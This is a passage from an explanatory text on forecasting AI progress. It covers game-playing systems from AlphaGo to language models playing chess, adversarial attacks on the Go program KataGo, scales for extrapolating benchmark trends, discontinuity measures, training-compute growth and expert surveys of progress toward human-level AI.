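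When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, AlphaGo scores it twice. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and the fast, crude policy plays the game to its end with result $z$. The final score is

$$V=(1-\lambda)v+\lambda z.$$

The version of AlphaGo that gave equal weight to its value network and rollouts when evaluating positions ($\lambda=0.5$) won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

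AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play trained the network to pick the single best one. AlphaGo therefore still depended on human games when it beat Fan Hui, although its search and value network made it far stronger than a network that only imitated people. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

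### Why games suited these methods

Training AlphaGo required the exact results of millions of games, which a computer could supply because the rules of Go are exact. A program that applies the rules simulates the game perfectly, since a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go. The program takes little computing power to run, any position can be set up again, and a loss does no damage. A simulation used to train a robot is not guaranteed to be accurate, because real floors and objects may behave differently from simulated ones.

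This allows far more practice than a person could ever get. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero played as many games as about 240 such people. Its skill is so dependent on practice that it is poor evidence about how well a program would learn a job in which each attempt takes a day and cannot be repeated.

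A clear score matters as much as fast practice, and a system must receive it often enough to learn from it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. DQN at first tried actions more or less at random, never reached the key, and ended its training with a score of zero. MuZero practiced far more and also scored zero. In Dota 2, OpenAI dealt with the same problem by choosing intermediate achievements to reward, such as gathering gold.

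Some games also suit neural networks better than others. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pattern in Go means much the same wherever it is on the board, which matches how image networks process a picture. In chess, some rules depend on the square and some pieces can act across the whole board, so success at Go did not guarantee success at chess.

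### From one game to many

Deep Blue's engineers would have had to start almost from scratch to make it play anything but chess. DQN was much more general, because DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 Atari games. AlphaGo was less general than DQN, because it learned from human Go games and its training exploited the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game.

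AlphaZero did without these aids. It started from random play with only the rules, and DeepMind used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of randomness added to encourage exploration. Its network learned to predict both the result of the game and the moves its search selected, and the improved network then made the search better.

The matches used one minute per move. AlphaZero won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and lost eight. It beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60–40 at Go. Against Stockfish, its 28 wins and 72 draws add up to 64 points out of 100. By the Elo formula, this corresponds to a lead of

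$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36}\approx 100\text{ points},$$

which is a clear lead but a smaller one than "28 wins to none" suggests. Stockfish's supporters objected that the fixed time per move and the small memory allowance had weakened it. DeepMind played a longer match under better conditions for its 2018 paper in *Science*, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000. The objection was fair about the first match, but the result survived.

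AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's learned judgement made up for a search nearly 900 times slower. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that play can be both general and strong.

MuZero went further by searching without the rules. It turned the current position into a list of numbers, learned to predict how the list would change after each move, and searched through these predictions. This also let it play Atari games without being given their rules. However, it still practised in the real game, which supplied the legal moves and the results. It therefore learned its model from a perfect simulator, which is easier than learning without one.

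In all of this work, the same algorithm could learn many games, but each trained system played only one. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, and the one that played Go could not play chess. MuZero likewise had a separate training run for every Atari game. Skill could fail to carry over even to a slightly different version of the same game. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained a successor of DQN on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Its score collapsed when they moved the paddle slightly higher, a change a person would hardly have noticed.

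A forecaster in 2018 could truthfully have written that one algorithm plays chess, shogi and Go better than anyone. Writing "one program" would have been wrong and would have suggested that the third game required less training than the first.

### Restricted matches in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are closer to ordinary life than chess is. Players act in real time, see only part of the map, and make thousands of decisions in each game. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. StarCraft II players build an economy and an army.

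OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five's most important tests against people, the match with OG and a public event called OpenAI Arena. The game then had 117 characters, each with its own abilities, but the OG match allowed only 17. Seventeen characters allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-member teams, while 117 allow about $2.2\times10^{16}$, so the match allowed less than one four-billionth of the possible line-ups. The rules also excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Human-written scripts determined what the program bought and controlled the unit that delivered it.

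OpenAI Five had practised only this reduced version of Dota 2, while OG were experts at the full game and had little experience of the reduced one. The win shows that self-play could produce excellent teamwork and long-term play in a complicated game, but not how well the program would have done at the full game.

AlphaStar's first matches had different restrictions. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. All ten games used one map and one of the game's three factions, the Protoss, although TLO usually played another. AlphaStar could also view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. When DeepMind tested a version that used a camera, MaNa beat it in a live game.

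DeepMind then removed most of these advantages. The final AlphaStar used a camera view, played all three factions on the normal maps, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously against people on the official game server and ranked above 99.8% of them. This result is stronger than the ten wins in January but weaker than beating the world champion, and forecasters still dispute which milestones it met.

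### Losses to unusual strategies

MaNa won his live game against AlphaStar partly by repeatedly threatening its base with a few units in a flying transport, because AlphaStar kept bringing its whole army home to deal with them. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games in the Arena event, but some teams found ways to beat it. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came after he played a move to which the program had assigned a very low probability. A forecaster could have dismissed these isolated games as rare lapses.

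KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

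The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against a KataGo that did not search. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

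This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well above the best human level. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

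People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs with the same attack.

Fixing a known weakness may not stop an adversary that keeps training. KataGo's developer started some of its self-play games from ring positions, and the old adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence, each against newly trained adversaries.

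| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from chosen positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

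The rows come from different adversaries, so they don't show how one attack weakens with more search. The 91% attack, for example, used an entirely new trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The defences did help, because successful attacks took more resources and KataGo won most of its games against every attack it had trained against. None of the defences taught KataGo the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs learn easily.

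The transformer result rules out the explanation that the weakness came from the image-style networks that Go programs had used. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because opponents that play the way a program does may never exploit some of its mistakes. If so, the finding would be relevant to other systems trained by self-play, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Methods like the one behind Pluribus, which aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, may produce programs with fewer such weaknesses.

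KataGo's Elo rating still correctly predicts results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. The rating is an average over such opponents, and the Elo formula assumes that strength is a single scale. But KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so ratings on one scale can't describe all these results. A baseline can include "superhuman at Go" if it means typical strength. A forecaster who needs a system to resist deliberate attack should record separately whether it does.

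### General-purpose models at the board

Large language models can attempt chess or poker without separate training for each game, but until recently they played chess badly. In July 2025 the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen beat ChatGPT without losing a piece, according to El Periódico.

The following month, Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where models play each other. Eight models entered the first chess exhibition, using only text and no chess software. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok. A perfect record against other language models is weak evidence of strength against people, and the organisers admitted at the launch that the models did not play very well.

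Tests with outside opponents gave weaker results. *ChessArena* (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated only one of its models, o3 at a low reasoning setting, above the average chess.com user. The average rating on the site is about 611, and Carlsen's was 2839.

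An older result seems to contradict these. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. The difference probably comes from the test conditions. Continuing a written record of a game is easier for a model than following instructions and choosing a move from a described position. The opponents and rating formulas also differ, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that ratings of chess language models cannot be fairly compared across papers or with ratings on online platforms.

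By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess table. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports a large gain over the previous Gemini generation. Google also added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing in conversation, and the same two models led at Werewolf. Since the models there play only each other, the rankings cannot show how the models compare with people or with a specialised program such as Pluribus.

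Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen provide a better comparison for chess. In autumn 2026, they had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs of different strengths and placed the results on the rating scale of the chess site Lichess.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median International Master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
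| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), an article about the study, gives the figure for Leela, a specialised chess program. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4.5% against the median grandmaster and 1% against the Leela network, which is even stronger when it searches. With only 32 games, each model's rating could easily be off by 100 points, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain, but the gap to grandmasters is too large to be chance. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the newer general-purpose models that were already available.

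Their other measurements may explain why the models still lose. They counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with the best move. On positions from human games, Gemini avoided such mistakes 89% of the time. At that rate, a player would make four or five serious mistakes in a 40-move game, which would be good enough to beat most amateurs but not a chess program that exploits every mistake.

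Specialised training closes most of the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the Leela network and trained the combination to choose moves and explain them. It reached a rating of 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster, with about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest general models. But it relies on Leela, a narrow chess system, to interpret the board, so its rating is evidence of what narrow and general systems can do together.

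A general-purpose model can also write a chess program instead of playing directly. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess programs that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best, written in Java, was rated about 2096 against calibrated opponents, while the weakest that could be rated were at a few hundred. A 2026 baseline such as "general-purpose models cannot play chess like a grandmaster" should therefore specify whether the model may use tools, since a model allowed to run Stockfish can play better than any human.

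## Turning performance records into a rate of progress

A single entry in a capability baseline doesn't show how fast performance is improving. A forecaster who knows only that the best ImageNet program had a top-5 error of 15.3% in 2012 can't tell whether machines will match the practised annotator's 5.1% in two years or in forty. The forecaster also needs earlier scores, and which scores they choose and what scale they plot them on can change the forecast by decades.

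### Three scales for the same errors

The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012. The simplest forecast draws a straight line through these two points. The error fell by 6.45 percentage points a year and had 10.2 points left to fall, so the line reaches 5.1% after

$$\frac{15.3-5.1}{6.45}\approx 1.6\text{ years}.$$

The same line reaches zero after 2.4 years and then predicts negative error rates, so it has to fail eventually. A constant proportional fall avoids this. The 2012 error was 54% of the 2010 error, and 5.1% is a third of 15.3%. If the error keeps shrinking by the same proportion, it reaches 5.1% after

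$$2\times\frac{\ln(5.1/15.3)}{\ln(15.3/28.2)}\approx 3.6\text{ years}.$$

The contest took place in the autumn, so these forecasts are for spring 2014 and spring 2016. Six networks working together got below 5.1% in February 2015, and a single network did so that December. The straight-line forecast is closer to the February result and the proportional forecast is closer to the December one, so these results don't show which scale was better.

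AI Impacts considers a straight-line fall in the raw error rate unlikely, because getting from 50% to 49% should be easier than getting from 2% to 1%. It suggests using either the proportional scale or the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs per mistake. That number rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 6.5 in 2012. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, it would take 8.7 years from 2012 to reach 19.6, which is equivalent to an error rate of 5.1%.

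The table gives the year in which each method predicts an error rate of 5.1%, using different pairs of contest results.

| Scores used | Straight line in error rate | Constant proportional fall | Straight line in photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 (28.2%, 25.8%) | 2020 | 2030 | 2059 |
| 2010 and 2012, contest data only (28.2%, 16.4%) | 2014 | 2017 | 2023 |
| 2010 and 2012, extra training data (28.2%, 15.3%) | 2014 | 2016 | 2021 |

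Adding the 2012 results moved the forecasts 6 to 38 years earlier, because AlexNet entered the contest that year. Forecasts made at the end of 2011 would have been too late on every scale.

The scale matters much less when the target is close. All three methods predict that machines would go from a 15.3% error rate to the second annotator's 12.0% within about 15 months, and the 2013 winner reached 11.7%.

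It would help if one scale were the natural one. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that any measure that grows in a straight line can be turned into one that grows exponentially, and the reverse. Take a chess player's Elo rating $R$ and define a new rating $X=10^{R/400}$. The Elo formula for A's expected score against B becomes

$$E_A=\frac{X_A}{X_A+X_B},$$

which gives the same prediction for every game. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is a straight line. On the new scale, they improved by a third each year and doubled every 2.4 years. No game result can show which description is right.

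Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before people argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. A commenter objected that games only rank players, so any number attached to their strength is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this might be true of chess but thought that image recognition had a clear natural measure, the error rate. AI Impacts' argument about halving a 2% error is a good reason to doubt that. The error rate is easy to understand, but each percentage point may not take the same effort.

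Progress can also slow because performance is near a ceiling. If a chess program makes an imperfect move once in 100 and plays 50 moves a game, it plays half its games perfectly. It therefore earns at least 25% of the points against a perfect opponent, whose rating is at most about 200 points higher. Princeton CITP cited research that put perfect play at around 3600 and the best programs of 2018 at 3400 to 3500, so it expected ratings to level off within a few years. The University at Buffalo's later figure of over 3600 for the best programs doesn't prove that this ceiling was too low, because the figure may be based on a different pool of players.

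### Charts that set human performance at 100%

To put several benchmarks on one chart, people often rescale each so that human performance is 100%, as TIME magazine has done. For ImageNet, one way is to count the 2010 winner as 0% and the practised annotator as 100%. A program with error rate $e$ then scores

$$\frac{28.2-e}{28.2-5.1}\times 100\%.$$

This puts AlexNet at 51%, GoogLeNet at 93%, ResNet at 107% and the 2017 winner at 112%. The line climbs steeply towards the human level and then has to flatten, because a program that made no mistakes would score only 122%. As a result, progress appears to slow once machines reach the human level. On a proportional scale, ResNet scores 121% and the 2017 winner 148%, and the slowdown mostly disappears.

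Averages of such percentages need similar care. In early 2016, Brundage reported that the best Atari programs had a median score across games well above 100% of the human figure, and a mean of around 600%. A few scores many times the human figure can pull the mean far above the result for a typical game. The mean therefore can't show whether any games remain unsolved, and a few were still unsolved at that time.

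### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Two scores on the same scale may come from projects with very different resources. In Brundage's example, AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000 as its hardware grew from 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics chip (GPU), which runs neural networks quickly, to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. On one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than Zen's newest version.

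Those programs ran on far less hardware than AlphaGo. Brundage could find none that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Facebook's was the only rival he knew of that used GPUs. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the published comparison suggested. He couldn't say how much better, because nobody had run the older programs on a cluster like AlphaGo's.

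His second adjustment was for data. Nobody yet knew how much AlphaGo needed the human games it had learned from. The following year, AlphaGo Zero trained only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the top-ranked player Ke Jie (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). So human games were not necessary, at least for a company that could afford enough self-play.

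The third adjustment was for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, several with long experience of Go programming, while Facebook had one or two. Facebook's program had still risen by two or three amateur grades in a few months. Brundage thought anyone who expected a large expert team to make progress should be less surprised by AlphaGo.

Other specialists were very surprised. David Fotland, who had written a successful Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. He and Brundage could both be right, because the best program did suddenly get much stronger, but much of that jump may have come from a company spending far more on Go than anyone had before.

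The right rate to use depends on the question. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) recommends tracking several "states of the art", such as the best performance on an ordinary computer and the best on the largest cluster. Performance on an ordinary computer matters more for predicting whether small firms will soon use a technology, while performance on the largest cluster matters more for predicting when a program will first beat a champion.

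The contributions of better algorithms and better hardware are hard to separate. Brundage cites a 2013 study of several fields in which better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. For chess, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50–70% of progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power. That estimate comes from fast games between old and new versions of one program, Stockfish, and may not hold for longer games.

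Hardware and algorithms also interact. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no good way to use them. A new search method in 2006 gave them one. The improvement afterwards required both the method and the processors, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

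### Three forecasts for Go

Go is a good test of these choices because several people made forecasts about it. In 2008, the program MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone head start. *How long until a computer beats a pro*, by Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, then estimated how long it would take a computer to play as well as Kim without a head start.

One of MoGo's programmers had said doubling the computation let it win 63% of games against itself with half the computation. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so each full stone needed four times the computation. If computers doubled in power every two years, that meant four years per stone. Kim thought a game with an eight-stone head start would be hard for him, which left eight stones to gain, or 32 years. This gives a date of about 2040, but AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015.

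Hearn's estimate of the gain from extra computation was roughly right. By the Elo formula, winning 63% of games after a doubling of computation corresponds to a lead of about 92 points. AlphaGo gained at least 800 points over the roughly eight doublings from one GPU to 280, or about 100 points per doubling. Hearn went wrong by assuming that computing power would grow only as fast as chips improved, and that methods would stay the same. Hearn recognised that the second assumption was pessimistic, but thought better methods would save only about a decade.

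In 2011, according to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the overall trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. His prediction was one year too early if superhuman play began with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in 2016, and two years too early if it began in 2017, the date Grace uses because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that May. Yamashita's trend already included improvements in methods, so he didn't have to predict them separately.

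The result was partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks someone who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have revised the date. The data also contained large inconsistencies. The site computer-go.info compiled games played on very different hardware, with one program running on a two-core laptop and another, AlphaGo, on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The site's graph relies on human ratings from different national and online systems, and assumes that a one-stone difference means the same at every level.

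Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, relied on judgement and expected a win over a professional to take another decade. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage argues that forecasts from explicit models are generally more accurate than intuition, and Yamashita's was more accurate than Coulom's. But Hearn's model was less accurate than Hearn's own guess of about ten years. A model that omits most of the causes of progress can be less accurate than a guess by someone with a rough sense of all of them.

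### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

People often say that a result was "ahead of trend". AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this into a number, which it calls the size of the discontinuity:

$$\text{discontinuity}=\frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}}-\text{years since the last record}.$$

Suppose a technology improved by two units a year until it reached 600, and five years later a new record reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years passed, so the discontinuity is the remaining 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least ten years and classes those of at least 100 years as large.

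Before AlexNet, the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points a year. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, to 16.4%. That is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, a discontinuity of about three years. AI Impacts gets a discontinuity of four years on the proportional scale and six years using the reciprocal of the error. It therefore concludes that the discontinuity was not more than ten years on any of these measures.

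This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds. On the raw scale, even a program that made no mistakes would have represented only $25.8/2.4=10.75$ years of progress, a discontinuity of 9.75 years, so no result in the 2012 contest could have passed the ten-year threshold. On the reciprocal scale, an error rate of about 13.3% would have passed it. The rate of progress is also based on only two contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the trend before AlexNet is entirely ambiguous.

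Interpreting longer records also requires judgement. AI Impacts usually treats a trend as either linear or exponential, leans towards exponential when the choice is unclear, and doesn't assume a new, faster trend until there have been two jumps in a row. It calculates past rates from the first and last points of a period rather than from a line of best fit. A researcher then decides whether each jump is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from an established trend.

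These decisions can change the answer completely. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined the size of Royal Navy warships, measured by tonnage and by displacement. It found 17 discontinuities of 10 to 100 years when it assumed a linear or exponential trend, but none of more than ten years when it assumed a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts investigated, 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are more like an upper limit for technology in general. The Elo rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts notes that its largest jump, four years in 2008, came partly from faster computers in the rating tests, so even a fairly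 regular trend can be affected by changes in test conditions.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Another way to measure speed is by how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
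| StarCraft | Early 1998 | Late 2018 (high professional level) | About 21 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38, and at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |

If a new system has just reached beginner level at some task, these cases suggest that it will take between 3 and 49 years to reach the top. That range is too wide to be very useful in a forecast, so it matters why the times differ.

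Part of the difference comes from who sets the top of the human range. For ImageNet, it is one annotator who had practised on 500 images, while for chess it is the best player in the world after a lifetime of study. A chess program that only had to beat someone with a few days of practice would have crossed the range far sooner. AI Impacts says nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do on ImageNet, because hardly anyone takes up labelling photographs.

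The endpoints for games are uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. If Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 counts instead, the crossing took 40 years rather than 49. The starting rating of about 800 in 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

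The estimates for draughts and StarCraft have similar problems. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends the period at the match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the period at AlphaStar's win over MaNa, which shows that the program played at a high professional level, but not that it was better than every human player. The starting date for StarCraft comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

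The times also count every calendar year equally, however many people were working on the task. computer-go.info describes the earliest Go programs as the work of a few amateurs, and large corporations joined only near the end. If effort and computing power matter, the decades that chess and Go took are a poor guide to a task that several rich companies start on together. ImageNet's three-year crossing is the only one that took place entirely after 2012, when training systems on GPUs was becoming common. But ImageNet also has the lowest top level, which could also explain the short crossing, and five tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

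AlphaGo went from amateur to professional strength through hardware alone. Brundage took this to suggest that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range, which would be a reason to expect AI systems to cross it quickly. He also noted that Atari programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. But the slow progress in chess and Go shows that machines can take decades to cross the human range when resources grow slowly. A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly resources are growing, as well as where the system is in the human range.

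### The growth of training compute

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a system, is one of the easier resources to measure. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated it in petaflop/s-days for well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.

AlexNet had trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips achieved a third of their top speed, which gives

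$$2\times 0.00158\times 5.5\times 0.33\approx 0.006\text{ petaflop/s-days}.$$

Counting the calculations in the network directly gave nearly the same answer. Carey (2018) estimates in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. This is about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet used, or 18 doublings in roughly five years. OpenAI later estimated that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. At the older pace, compute would have grown less than sixfold in five years.

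OpenAI aimed only to get each figure right to within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters next to a factor of 300,000. The choice of systems matters more, because the trend describes the largest experiments rather than the most important ones. OpenAI's list of results with modest compute includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

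OpenAI thought the growth in compute could continue for several more years and that governments should prepare for rapid increases in AI's abilities. More compute seemed to improve performance predictably, at least in many existing fields. However, compute had grown mainly because developers paid to use more chips at once, and Carey asked how long anyone could afford this.

Compute for the largest experiments grew tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from an estimated $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumed that no private company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 tenfold steps, so the private sector could keep up for

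$$\log_{10}(2{,}000)\times(1.1\text{ to }1.4)\approx 3.6\text{ to }4.6\text{ years}.$$

A government willing to spend $200 billion could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware, a prediction Carey considered bold.

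People also disagreed about what the trend implied for the arrival of general AI. Carey used the median of several estimates to put the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years at 7 million petaflop/s-days. An optimist could point out that compute would soon pass that amount. But the estimates ranged from 200 to $7\times10^{13}$ petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already passed the lowest. Having as much compute as a brain helps only if the algorithm uses it about as well as a brain does.

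The same data also support a pessimistic argument. If going from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times the compute, each doubling produced less progress than people thought, and progress would slow when the money ran out. Carey argued that anyone who thinks general AI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to take more than six years, even if compute keeps growing at the same pace.

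Compute did not keep growing at that pace. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days and was one of the largest training runs made public by then. Extending the 2018 trend to that date gives about a million petaflop/s-days. Carey's figures imply that if the trend had lasted until 2026, a single experiment would now cost more than $8 trillion, at least eight times the world's annual spending on computer hardware when OpenAI published its analysis.

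The slowdown in compute didn't bring the slowdown in abilities that the pessimistic argument predicted. With about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. It used the transformer design and learned from a huge collection of text instead of from games against itself, and a graph of training compute doesn't show either change.

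## Estimating how much of the way to human level has been covered

Forecasters can extrapolate error rates or training compute, but nobody knows what value of either would correspond to human level across a whole field. The economist Robin Hanson avoids this problem by asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their field has covered.

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and considered what had changed in about twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in that time the field had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He calls this an "outside view",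 meaning a forecast based on the record of past work rather than on ideas about the work ahead.

### From a fraction to a date

Suppose a field has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in $n$ years. At a constant speed the whole distance takes $n/f$ years, so the time left is

$$\frac{n}{f}-n=\frac{n(1-f)}{f}.$$

For $n=20$, an answer of 5% leaves 380 years and an answer of 10% leaves 180. The result is very sensitive to the answer when $f$ is small. An answer of 1% leaves 1,980 years and an answer of 2% leaves 980, a difference of 1,000 years.

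Until 2017, Hanson kept asking experts he met at talks and conferences. The table lists most of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, along with the years left according to the formula.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
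| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
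| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

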